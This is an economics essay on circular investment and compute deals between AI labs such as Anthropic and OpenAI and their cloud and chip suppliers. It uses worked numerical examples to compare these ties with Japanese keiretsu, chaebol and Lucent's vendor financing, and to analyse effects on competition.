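Suppose a cloud provider buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab spends $8 billion of the money on the provider's compute and the rest on staff and other costs. The provider earns a 40% margin, so it spends $4.8 billion supplying the compute and makes a profit of $3.2 billion. Another investor then buys shares in the lab at twice the original price, and the provider raises the value of its own stake to match.

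| Step | Provider's cash | Provider's reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider buys the shares | −$10.0 billion | No change, since the shares are an asset |
| Lab pays for compute | +$8.0 billion | +$8.0 billion |
| Provider pays to supply it | −$4.8 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Share price doubles | No change | +$10.0 billion |
| Total | −$6.8 billion | +$13.2 billion |

The provider reports a profit of $13.2 billion but has $6.8 billion less cash than when it started. If the lab then fails, the provider has lost $6.8 billion. Subtracting the lab's spending from the investment would suggest a loss of only $2 billion.

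The exposure also depends on what the provider could otherwise have done with its data centres. If the provider had already paid for them and they would have stood empty, all $8 billion is extra money and only $2 billion is at risk. If another customer would have paid the same price, the provider would have earned its $3.2 billion anyway, and the investment puts the full $10 billion at risk.

Compute was scarce in 2026, so the higher figure is probably more accurate for the recent deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company blamed the loss partly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than similar compute under its long-term ones.

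Revaluation has had a far bigger effect on Amazon than in the example. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, about 13 times what it had invested. Amazon valued its convertible notes at about $79 for each share they convert into, but its preferred shares at about $56, because accounting rules treat the two differently. Anthropic valued the same notes $15.7 billion lower than Amazon did on the same day. Some gap is normal, because a borrower's valuation of its own debt reflects its own creditworthiness, but neither company has explained why this one is so large.

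### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table lists Anthropic's largest commitments to companies that rent it compute. The figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
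| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Google and other suppliers of Google's chips | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, prices and use |

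Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and must pay any shortfall, apart from certain adjustments and exceptions. But Google has to deliver the capacity before it can collect the money.

The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads them evenly over each contract. That is about half of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic could probably pay the minimums even if its growth stopped. But its total obligations reached $900.9 billion in a filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

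Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments to it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered to customers. It has been offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed minimums over several years, which would shift some of its risk to them.

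Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases its plans on a scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. But he also warned that customers will go to competitors if Anthropic buys too little compute. The plan's safety depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and few companies have grown fast enough to offer a useful precedent.

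### Sales through the providers' marketplaces

The providers also earn a fee when businesses buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces. These sales brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion. The share in the first half was 48%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The two figures imply that the share fell to roughly 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces may have stopped growing.

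Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). If a customer pays $100 for Claude and the cloud provider's fee is $15, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $15 expense. A company that recorded only the money it kept would report $85 of revenue for the same sale, so revenue is a poor basis for comparing labs that use different methods.

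Most of this money should come from outside the circle, because the buyers are other businesses. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude to use internally or in their products. When Amazon pays for Claude and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's compute, both companies report revenue even though no outside customer has paid.

### Google's revenue targets and Amazon's milestones

In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and to provide up to $20 billion more. Half of that additional amount remains after Google's purchase at the IPO. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can delay the payments tied to revenue if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic says in its filing that it has exceeded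 such targets before.

This arrangement protects Google but would make a revenue shortfall worse for Anthropic, which could lose access to Google's money while still owing Google an average of $16.5 billion a year for compute. Japanese companies, by contrast, expected their main bank to lend them more when they got into trouble.

Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon has also protected the $6.2 billion it lent Anthropic through older notes. When those notes fall due, Amazon can subtract what Anthropic owes it from certain payments it owes Anthropic, according to Zinner. For example, if Amazon owed $1 billion for its use of Claude, it could keep that money as repayment, while other creditors would have to wait for Anthropic to pay in cash.

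### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and leases equipment based on them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic cannot draw this amount in cash. In the simplest case, if a quarter's rent were $1 billion, Anthropic would give Broadcom a $1 billion note.

According to Rijo, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion at the normal 9% rate, or to $1.90 billion at the 13% rate that applies during a breach. Broadcom could also end up owning Anthropic shares, because the notes are convertible.

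The notes could cover about a third of a five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic warned investors that if it defaulted on certain terms, much of the remaining rent could come due immediately and it might lose some of its ability to pay with notes. Anthropic has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. The notes help Anthropic grow before its revenue catches up, but they offer little protection in a crisis.

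Broadcom has also brought in outside lenders. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The senior lenders have the first claim on the chips if the company cannot repay them. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom will support the chips' later value, up to the amount of the senior loans. Broadcom could therefore lose money on chips it has already sold if Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for too little to repay the lenders.

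### OpenAI's commitments and Nvidia's customers

OpenAI's headline commitments in October 2025 were of a similar size. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg survey that lists a $300 billion deal with the software and cloud company Oracle, contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with the smaller cloud provider CoreWeave, and an agreement to deploy tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD's chips.

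Headline figures like these do not separate minimum payments from maximum purchases. Before Anthropic published its contracts, for example, a press report put its commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. The filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over seven years, which Anthropic raised to $121.3 billion a week later. Zinner cautions that the press report and the filing may cover different agreements.

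Two of OpenAI's suppliers agreed to give it some of their own shares. The AMD deal could make OpenAI one of AMD's largest shareholders, and CoreWeave gave it $350 million of shares before going public. Shares given to a customer work much like a discount, except that their value rises if the supplier does well.

Nvidia invests in its customers and buys services from them. It has invested in OpenAI, and in 2025 it planned to put up to $2 billion into xAI in a financing round tied to Nvidia's chips. It also agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. That agreement gives CoreWeave some income even if demand from others is weak, which makes it safer for CoreWeave to buy more chips.

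### How common the pattern is

Frost and colleagues give the broadest count of such ties. They began with 1,246 AI firms in five layers of the industry: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. They took investment deals from PitchBook and commercial ties from FactSet, both data companies, and checked by hand for gaps. They found 972 relationships between 2021 and 2025 in which one AI firm had invested in another.

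AI firms depend heavily on one another for funding. Deals with at least one AI investor made up 55.2% of the value of all investment deals in AI firms. But only 28.7% of the value of the deals that AI firms joined as investors went to other AI firms.

Frost and colleagues call a relationship circular if the investor and the target also traded with each other at any time in the same five years. They divide these relationships into three types:

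1. The investor sells to the target, so money and goods flow the same way. AMD's agreement to buy Anthropic shares as it delivers chips would fit here. This type accounts for 64% of the relationships.
2. The investor buys from the target. Nvidia does this when it invests in its own suppliers.
3. Each firm sells to the other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft fit this type, because they sell compute to Anthropic and also buy Claude.

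Circular deals made up 16.1% of all deals but 46.4% of their total value, so the average circular deal was roughly four and a half times as large as the average non-circular one.

The study defines circular deals more broadly than most news stories do. Journalists usually call a deal circular when the investment came with a promise to buy the investor's products. Frost and colleagues would also count a chipmaker that bought shares in a start-up in 2021 and sold it a few chips in 2025, even if the two transactions were unrelated. Their figures therefore don't measure how often an investor requires a lab to spend the money on its products.

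The 46.4% figure is also based on the full value of each funding round. If a cloud provider puts $100 million into a $10 billion round for one of its customers, all $10 billion counts as circular, even if every other investor is a pension fund. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of money that came from trading partners.

### Ordinary vendor finance or inflated demand

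Smith distinguishes round-tripping from vendor financing, which looks similar in a diagram. In round-tripping, two start-ups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both report higher revenue, though neither has gained anything, and investors who look only at revenue may pay too much for their shares. In vendor financing, a supplier gives a customer money to buy a product that the customer actually wants.

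Anthropic's deals look much more like vendor financing. Anthropic uses the compute to serve businesses that pay for Claude, and it publishes the main terms of the deals. The long contracts also give it cheaper compute than it can rent at short notice.

The evidence has also become more favourable to the labs since 2025. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School, whom Smith quotes from the Bloomberg article, said then that AI firms had real products and customers but their spending was growing faster than their income. Anthropic's compute spending was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, 55% of revenue a year later, and 58% in the third quarter of 2026.

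Vendor financing can still make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a provider pays $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion, and the lab agrees in return to buy $8 billion of compute. The provider has in effect given the lab a $3 billion discount and sold the compute for $5 billion. But it reports $8 billion of revenue and records the $3 billion it overpaid as part of the value of its stake. The discount is hard to spot because the fair price of a fast-growing private lab is so uncertain. Anthropic's listing makes such a discount harder to hide, since anyone can now see what other investors pay for its shares.

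Investors also have trouble seeing how the companies depend on one another. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings in 2026 and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides had named. Google's parent, Alphabet, referred to Anthropic as "a private company". Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed an $11.6 billion agreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic did not name Akamai in its prospectus. Companies may omit what the rules do not require them to disclose, so these gaps are not evidence of wrongdoing. But an investor who reads only one company's filings could miss a large shared risk.

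### How losses could spread

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable. It expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also thought the financing had become more complex, more circular and less transparent, which made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

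If customers bought much less Claude than expected, Amazon would earn less in marketplace fees, its Anthropic stake would fall in value, and Anthropic might struggle to pay for its compute. That compute makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Amazon's three sources of income from Anthropic would all tend to fall together, whereas investors normally spread their money so that one holding can do well when another does badly.

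Amazon could still absorb the loss more easily than most of Anthropic's suppliers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's annual commitment to Amazon equals about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, and its annual commitment to Google equals about 4% of Alphabet's. The figure is about 39% for both Akamai and Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. Anthropic's annual commitment to Nscale, a data-centre company, is about 23 times Nscale's current revenue.

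The contracts that are easiest for Anthropic to leave can be the riskiest for the supplier. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, and from early 2027 it can begin cancelling with 90 days' notice. Cancelling in a downturn would save Anthropic a large bill, but SpaceX would need to find another customer for the chips just as demand for compute was falling.

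## Whether the AI partnerships fit the definition of a keiretsu

The AI partnerships lack two of the five marks of a keiretsu, mutual shareholdings and shared control. The companies may be heavily exposed to one another's losses, but that alone does not make them a group. They have a weak version of the main bank and some preferential trade. The fifth mark, rescue of troubled members, is untested because no leading lab has needed it yet. The partnerships more closely resemble a vertical keiretsu, in which a manufacturer holds shares in its suppliers, except that here the suppliers, the cloud providers, mostly hold shares in their customers, the labs.

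### Shares in both directions

None of the known agreements gives a lab shares in Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Other suppliers have made such agreements, and the largest by far is the chipmaker AMD's deal with OpenAI. The contract, included in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), gives OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

OpenAI has to earn the shares in stages. The first batch depends on AMD delivering one gigawatt of chips (the industry measures large orders by the power the chips draw). To get all of the shares, OpenAI and its partners must buy six gigawatts before October 2030. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

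OpenAI's warrant would let it buy AMD shares worth $72.6 billion for $1.6 million, based on the closing price on 23 November 2026 (Scott, 2026, *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*). Meta has a similar warrant, and if it and OpenAI both received all their shares, each would own about 8% of AMD. AMD did not expect either company to be able to buy any shares before mid-January 2027.

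In its announcement, OpenAI described the warrant as a way "to further align strategic interests". The contract, however, calls it a "material inducement" for OpenAI to buy AMD's chips, and both companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. Meta's warrant also suggests that these warrants are discounts, since AMD seems to offer such terms to very large customers in general. At $600 a share, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, a discount of $16 billion for each gigawatt it bought.

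One clause in OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares resembles the keiretsu practice of requiring members to give notice before they sold one another's shares. OpenAI must give AMD five business days' notice before it transfers ten million shares or more, and it needs AMD's consent to sell to anyone on a restricted list. But neither rule applies to ordinary sales on the stock market, so OpenAI could sell its whole stake there. It also has no vote until it exercises the warrant.

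The deal gave AMD no shares in OpenAI. AMD has instead bought shares in Anthropic, so OpenAI may end up owning part of a company that owns part of its main rival. This would be a chain of ownership in which OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to protect each other.

### Control by several members voting together

Anthropic's IPO looked a little like the Mitsubishi companies' joint purchase of Yowa Real Estate's shares in the 1950s. Seven chip and cloud suppliers together agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

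Unlike the Mitsubishi companies, which bought voting shares, Anthropic's suppliers bought shares without votes. Those shares generally gain votes if an outsider buys them, so a supplier that keeps its shares does deny some votes to a hostile buyer. But a hostile buyer still could not win control, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board between them. OpenAI's foundation appoints its directors, so no combination of cloud providers controls that company either.

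Anthropic's contracts also limit how much its friendliest investors can own. Besides Amazon's 12% limit, Google's purchase agreement provided for fewer shares, with a note covering the rest, if the full amount would have taken Google past an agreed threshold (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). Japanese managers in the 1960s, by contrast, wanted friendly investors to hold as many of their companies' shares as possible.

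### The cloud provider as a main bank

A cloud provider, like a main bank, supplies capital and can watch its client's business closely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill the customers who buy Claude through their cloud marketplaces, so they can see a good part of Anthropic's sales as they happen.

The providers have less power to cut off a client than a main bank had. A main bank's loans were formally short-term, so it could refuse to renew them. Amazon and Google cannot demand repayment for shares they have bought. They have also promised compute for years ahead, and withholding it would probably release Anthropic from its minimum payments. They have more leverage over money they have not yet paid and capacity they have not yet promised.

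A main bank also organised the other lenders, which no cloud provider does for a lab. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, alongside its existing ties with Microsoft. If one backer refuses a request, a lab in that position can ask another.

The closest match was OpenAI's early relationship with Microsoft, which originally barred OpenAI from using any other cloud provider. Smaller labs may still be in a similar position. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, examined the 12 most valuable AI start-ups in 2025. Ten of them relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. These figures count the three providers together, so they do not show how many start-ups depended on only one.

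### Favours and rescues

Some of the trade is preferential. New OpenAI products go to Microsoft's cloud first, and Amazon's customers have had early access to Anthropic's models. But the companies negotiated these preferences, and an Anthropic spokesperson told SOMO that the early access and Amazon's investment were separate agreements.

The companies deal freely with their partners' rivals when no contract prevents it. OpenAI has bought computing capacity from Google, and Microsoft has put Anthropic's models into its own products, as Axios noted in 2025. Microsoft also moved quickly to offer models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, although they competed with OpenAI's. These dealings are weak evidence of group loyalty, and some are evidence against it.

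Amazon's latest payment to OpenAI is the nearest thing to a favour, but it looks like a supplier securing a customer. Amazon invested $15 billion at first and promised another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or achieved a major technical breakthrough. Amazon paid the rest in mid-2026, before either had happened, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, which draws on a *Financial Times* report. OpenAI was not in distress, and Amazon agreed to pay only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft and could buy more from Amazon.

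Sumitomo Bank kept Mazda in business, but most of the published terms of the AI partnerships would make a crisis harder for a lab. Google can hold back money if Anthropic's revenue disappoints, and Broadcom charges more interest during a breach. Instead of rescuing a lab, a provider might hire most of its staff and buy its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI and Amazon did with Adept AI, both smaller start-ups.

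If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon might well help it, but because Amazon's shares in it were worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, this would show only that Amazon was protecting its own money. Help from a company with nothing invested in Anthropic would be much better evidence that the companies form a group.

### A vertical keiretsu in reverse

A vertical keiretsu needs neither mutual shareholdings nor a presidents' club, so the AI partnerships can resemble one more easily. But Toyota owned shares in its parts suppliers, while Amazon and Google own shares in a customer, Anthropic, which buys compute from them.

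Owning a stake in a smaller company slightly weakens the larger company's incentive to exploit it on price, whether the larger company is the buyer or the seller. Suppose Toyota owns 20% of a supplier and forces it to accept ¥100 less for its parts. Toyota saves ¥100 and loses ¥20 through its shares. If Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, charges it $100 more for compute, Amazon gains $100 and loses $14.60 through its shares.

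The two arrangements differ more in how they share risk. Toyota seems to have absorbed a small part of the risk for the suppliers that depended on it most. Anthropic, the smaller company in its partnerships, has to pay Amazon and Google minimum amounts even if its customers leave. The providers risk building data centres for a client that might fail, but as long as the client can pay, it bears the risk of weak demand.

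Part of the trade resembles that in a keiretsu. When Microsoft buys Claude for its own products, it is buying from a supplier in which it holds shares, as Toyota did. *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the company's deal with Anthropic and Nvidia: "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other."

### Labs with several rival investors

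A Japanese company could be a member of a group while having ties to others, as Hitachi did when it sat in three presidents' clubs. What a lab does when its investors want different things is therefore a better test of membership than how many investors it has. When OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, Microsoft considered suing but eventually gave up its exclusive rights. OpenAI is hard to describe as a member of Microsoft's group if it can bring in a rival of Microsoft and then get Microsoft to change their contract.

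Google's position is different because it has a leading lab of its own. The horizontal groups generally tried to have one large company in each industry, so a group that had Gemini would have no place for Claude. Google owns Gemini outright, but it has no vote at Anthropic, a customer and competitor in which it has invested, so Anthropic is fairly clearly outside the company. Siegler reads such stakes as hedges, which makes sense only if Google does not control Anthropic.

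Microsoft has a much stronger tie to OpenAI than to Anthropic. If any pair of these companies still resembles a small vertical keiretsu, it is Microsoft and OpenAI, but each now does large amounts of business with the other's competitors.

Amazon has little reason to care which of the two labs is more successful. 张 reports that Amazon wants both to use its Trainium chips and sell models through its cloud. Its stakes therefore tie each lab to Amazon without tying the labs to each other.

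Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD each have ties to both labs, so a group that included every company connected by shares would cover most of the industry, much like the "mega-blob" that Axios described. Defining the group this way is useful for tracing how losses might spread, but it is little help in judging loyalty, because it leaves few outsiders over whom members could favour one another.

### Chaebol, Lucent and Kleiner Perkins

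The chaebol are South Korean business groups, such as Samsung and Hyundai, that a founding family usually controls through the companies' shares in one another. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars in the late 1990s to new telephone companies so that they could buy its products. Many of those companies failed after 2000. Kleiner Perkins used "keiretsu" for the start-ups it funded.

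| Mark | AI partnerships | Chaebol | Lucent and its customers | Kleiner Perkins and its start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual shareholdings | Almost none | Often, in chains or loops | None to speak of | Mostly one-way, from the fund |
| Joint control by members | No | No, a family controls them | No | No |
| Coordinating financier | Several financiers, none in charge | The family coordinates | Lucent lent but did not coordinate | Yes, informally |
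| Favouritism | Some, by contract | Strong | Loans tied to purchases | Some, through introductions |
| Costly rescues | Untested | Common before the 1997 crisis | Lucent had its own loans to protect | Little evidence |

The chaebol comparison fits the partnerships worst, because nobody controls both a cloud provider and the lab it invests in. Money often circulates among the AI companies, but they don't own each other in a circle. Companies in the Hyundai chaebol have long done so, with Hyundai Motor owning shares in Kia, Kia in the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, and Mobis in Hyundai Motor. The comparison fits Elon Musk's companies better. According to SOMO, he used his ownership of X and Tesla to get Nvidia chips for his lab xAI.

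Lucent is a better example of the financial danger than any keiretsu. When a customer it had lent money to failed, Lucent lost both the loan and the future sales, and its earlier sales turned out to have depended partly on its own money. Broadcom's notes, which Anthropic uses instead of cash to pay for chips, are the closest present-day equivalent. But Lucent's case does not show what happens when a supplier also resells its customer's product, sees its prices and competes with it.

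Kleiner Perkins is the best example of how an investor can link companies without controlling them, by sharing information and making introductions. But unlike the cloud providers, its partners did not sell the start-ups their most expensive input, so they had less to gain from the start-ups' spending.

### Which Japanese findings carry over

A finding about the keiretsu applies to the AI partnerships only if whatever produced it is also present in them.

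By that rule, the finding that main banks kept most of the benefit of their lending can apply to some labs. It depended on clients being unable to borrow elsewhere, and a start-up with one cloud provider may be in a similar position. Anthropic has three large providers and now publishes its accounts, so it should be harder to overcharge. The finding that car-parts makers did better when they depended less on the carmaker and the carmaker depended more on them should apply more widely, because it concerns bargaining power and does not require either side to own shares.

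Japanese banks may have discouraged risky projects because they were mainly lenders. Amazon and Google are mainly shareholders in Anthropic, and they also earn money when it buys compute from them for an ambitious project, so they have much less reason for caution than a bank. Anthropic's creditors, such as Broadcom and the banks that finance its chips, are more like the Japanese banks in this respect.

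Keiretsu helped weak members at the expense of strong ones, but the AI partnerships probably do not. That help was strongest among companies with seats in a presidents' club, and the labs have no equivalent. A provider could still help one lab at another's expense by giving it scarce chips first, but it would have more reason to favour the lab that paid more or was growing faster, which would widen the gap between them.

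Japanese banks' lending to keep failing clients in business depended on insured deposits and bank capital rules, neither of which applies to cloud providers. Some of the banks behind Anthropic's chip financing have insured deposits and are subject to capital rules, so bad loans are more likely to stay on their books, although Broadcom's support for the value of the chips gives those banks fewer losses to hide.

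Cross-shareholdings protected Japanese managers from their shareholders, and managers became easier to challenge as companies sold those shares. Anthropic's founders are also well protected, but by their own special share, so they would be just as hard to remove if Amazon and Google sold their entire stakes.

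## Effects on competition

The partnerships could weaken competition even though they do not amount to a keiretsu. A cloud provider might compete less hard with a lab it partly owns, or refuse compute to the lab's rivals. It might also use what it learns as a supplier to win the lab's customers. Economists can say fairly exactly when some of this behaviour would be profitable, but finding out whether it has happened is much harder.

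### Softer rivalry

When Amazon raises the price of its Nova models, some of the customers it loses switch to Anthropic's Claude. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it gets back a little of what they spend, and the price increase costs it less than it otherwise would.

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, built a general framework around this logic. On each lost sale, the investor recovers

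b × d × m

where b is the investor's share of the rival's profit, d is the diversion ratio (the fraction of lost customers who switch to that rival) and m is the rival's profit on a sale. If three in ten of Nova's lost customers switch to Claude and Anthropic earns $50 on each, Amazon's 14.6% stake recovers 0.146 × 0.3 × $50, or $2.19. This affects Amazon's pricing about as much as a $2.19 rise in the cost of serving each customer. If Amazon owned all of Anthropic, it would recover $15.

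Google may have more reason to compete less aggressively, because Gemini is one of Claude's closest competitors. If half of Gemini's lost customers chose Claude, Google would recover an average of $3.35 per lost sale through its 13.4% stake in Anthropic.

The providers also earn money from Claude besides the returns on their shares. If all the customers who left Nova for Claude bought it through Amazon's marketplace, and Amazon kept a $15 fee on each sale, Amazon would recover another $4.50 for each customer Nova lost, about twice what it recovers through its shares. Extra compute sales would add to this only once Anthropic's purchases passed the minimum it has to pay anyway. Selling the shares might therefore remove the smaller part of Amazon's incentive to compete less hard against Claude.

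Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of the partnerships, makes a similar argument about SpaceX based only on its sales to Anthropic. SpaceX owns the lab xAI and has bought Cursor, a programming tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Jing suggests that SpaceX might avoid competing directly with such a valuable customer. But if it did, some of the customers it gave up would go to OpenAI or Google, and their business would not add to SpaceX's sales to Anthropic.

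Salop and O'Brien treat a financial interest separately from control because a financial interest changes how the investor behaves, while control can change how the company it invests in behaves. Amazon's shares in Anthropic therefore give Amazon a reason to compete less with Claude, but they give Anthropic no reason to compete less with Nova. Anthropic owns no part of Amazon, and Amazon has no votes it could use to influence Anthropic's prices.

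### Common owners and the airline dispute

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, an arrangement economists call common ownership. If one lab cuts its price to take customers from the other, an owner of both gains on one stake and loses on the other, and the lower price reduces the labs' combined profit. Economists have argued about common ownership most in the case of American airlines, where the same large investment funds own shares in several competing carriers.

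Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that ticket prices on a route tended to rise when common ownership of the airlines flying it increased. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a presentation on the debate, notes that they used Salop and O'Brien's framework. Their measure of common ownership adds up, for every pair of airlines j and k on a route,

s(j) × s(k) × w(j,k)

where s is an airline's market share and w is a weight showing how far the investors who influence airline j also profit from airline k.

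The measure can change even when no investor buys or sells a share. Suppose two airlines each carry 50% of a route's passengers and the weight is 0.2 in both directions. The measure is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.2, or 1,000. If one airline grows to 80% of the route, the measure falls to 640. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline results and found that the link with prices came from the market shares, not from the ownership or control parts of the measure. Airlines win and lose market share partly because of their prices, so this link can appear even if the funds have no influence.

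O'Brien helped create the framework but has since criticised how other economists use it. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019), he wrote that the empirical work behind the debate "is not well tethered to economic theory". According to a summary by Bates White, the consulting firm where O'Brien and Keith Waehrer were partners, the two warned in another paper that the usual method can easily find an effect of common ownership on prices where none exists. Economists also lack a good way to measure how much control a minority investor has, so they have to assume it.

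A similar study of AI would be even less reliable because there are only a few leading labs. The price of a given quality of model has also fallen while cloud providers' stakes have grown, so a simple comparison would suggest that common ownership makes AI cheaper, a claim no better supported than its opposite. The airline funds also differ from the cloud providers in that they can vote their shares and do not sell the airlines fuel or resell their tickets.

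### Refusing compute to a rival lab

A cloud provider that owns part of one AI lab can profit from refusing to sell compute to another. Suppose the refusal costs the provider $100 million in profit but weakens the rival, so that the provider's partner wins some of the rival's customers and earns $400 million more. If the provider gains only through its shares, the refusal is profitable when its stake is above 25%, because a quarter of $400 million is $100 million.

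At 14.6%, the refusal loses money if only the shares are counted, but the partner will probably need more compute to serve its new customers. The table includes $80 million of profit on that compute, as well as a 6% stake for the provider in the rival lab, which loses $300 million.

| Effect of the refusal | Provider's gain or loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to the rival | −$100 million | −$100 million |
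| 14.6% of the partner's extra profit | +$58 million | −$42 million |
| Extra cloud profit from the partner | +$80 million | +$38 million |
| 6% of the rival's loss | −$18 million | +$20 million |

The extra cloud profit makes cutting off a rival profitable in this case, so the size of the provider's stake is a poor guide to whether it would gain from doing so. The provider's stake in the rival reduces that gain somewhat but does not eliminate it.

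*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) analyses the shares-only case in general. If refusing to supply a customer's rival costs the supplier L and raises the customer's profit by G, a supplier with a stake α in the customer will refuse only if α is at least L/G. A full owner would refuse whenever G was larger than L. A partial stake therefore makes foreclosure less likely than a full merger would.

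The result reverses when the customer controls the supplier through a partial stake. Suppose a lab controls a cloud provider with a 40% stake, and making the provider refuse to serve a rival would gain the lab $60 million but lose the provider $100 million. A fully merged company would not do this, because it would lose $40 million overall. But the lab keeps its whole gain and bears only $40 million of the provider's loss, so it comes out $20 million ahead while the other shareholders bear the rest. Toyota's stakes in its parts makers ran in this more dangerous direction, from customer to supplier. No lab controls a hyperscaler, so the AI stakes are safer in this respect.

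Non-voting shares help protect Anthropic's independence from the cloud providers that invest in it, but they do little to protect competing labs, because a provider can refuse to supply those labs without having a vote at Anthropic.

Economists disagree about whether a partial owner's other ways of making money from the lab affect its decision to cut off the lab's rivals. In Levy and colleagues' model, an owner with control can overcharge its customer by a fixed sum. This doesn't affect the decision, because the owner collects the sum whether or not it cuts off the rival. By contrast, the $80 million in the example arrives only if the partner grows. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* finds that a partial owner's incentive to cut off rivals can be higher than, equal to or lower than a fully merged company's, depending on how the owner can extract profit.

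When chips are scarce, a cloud provider loses less by refusing to rent to its partner's rival. If another customer is waiting for the same capacity, refusal might cost the provider $10 million instead of $100 million, and a 2.5% stake in the partner would be enough to make refusal profitable. But refusal does little to help the partner if the rival can rent from another provider. If the partner would gain only $40 million and the provider would still lose $100 million, no stake would be large enough.

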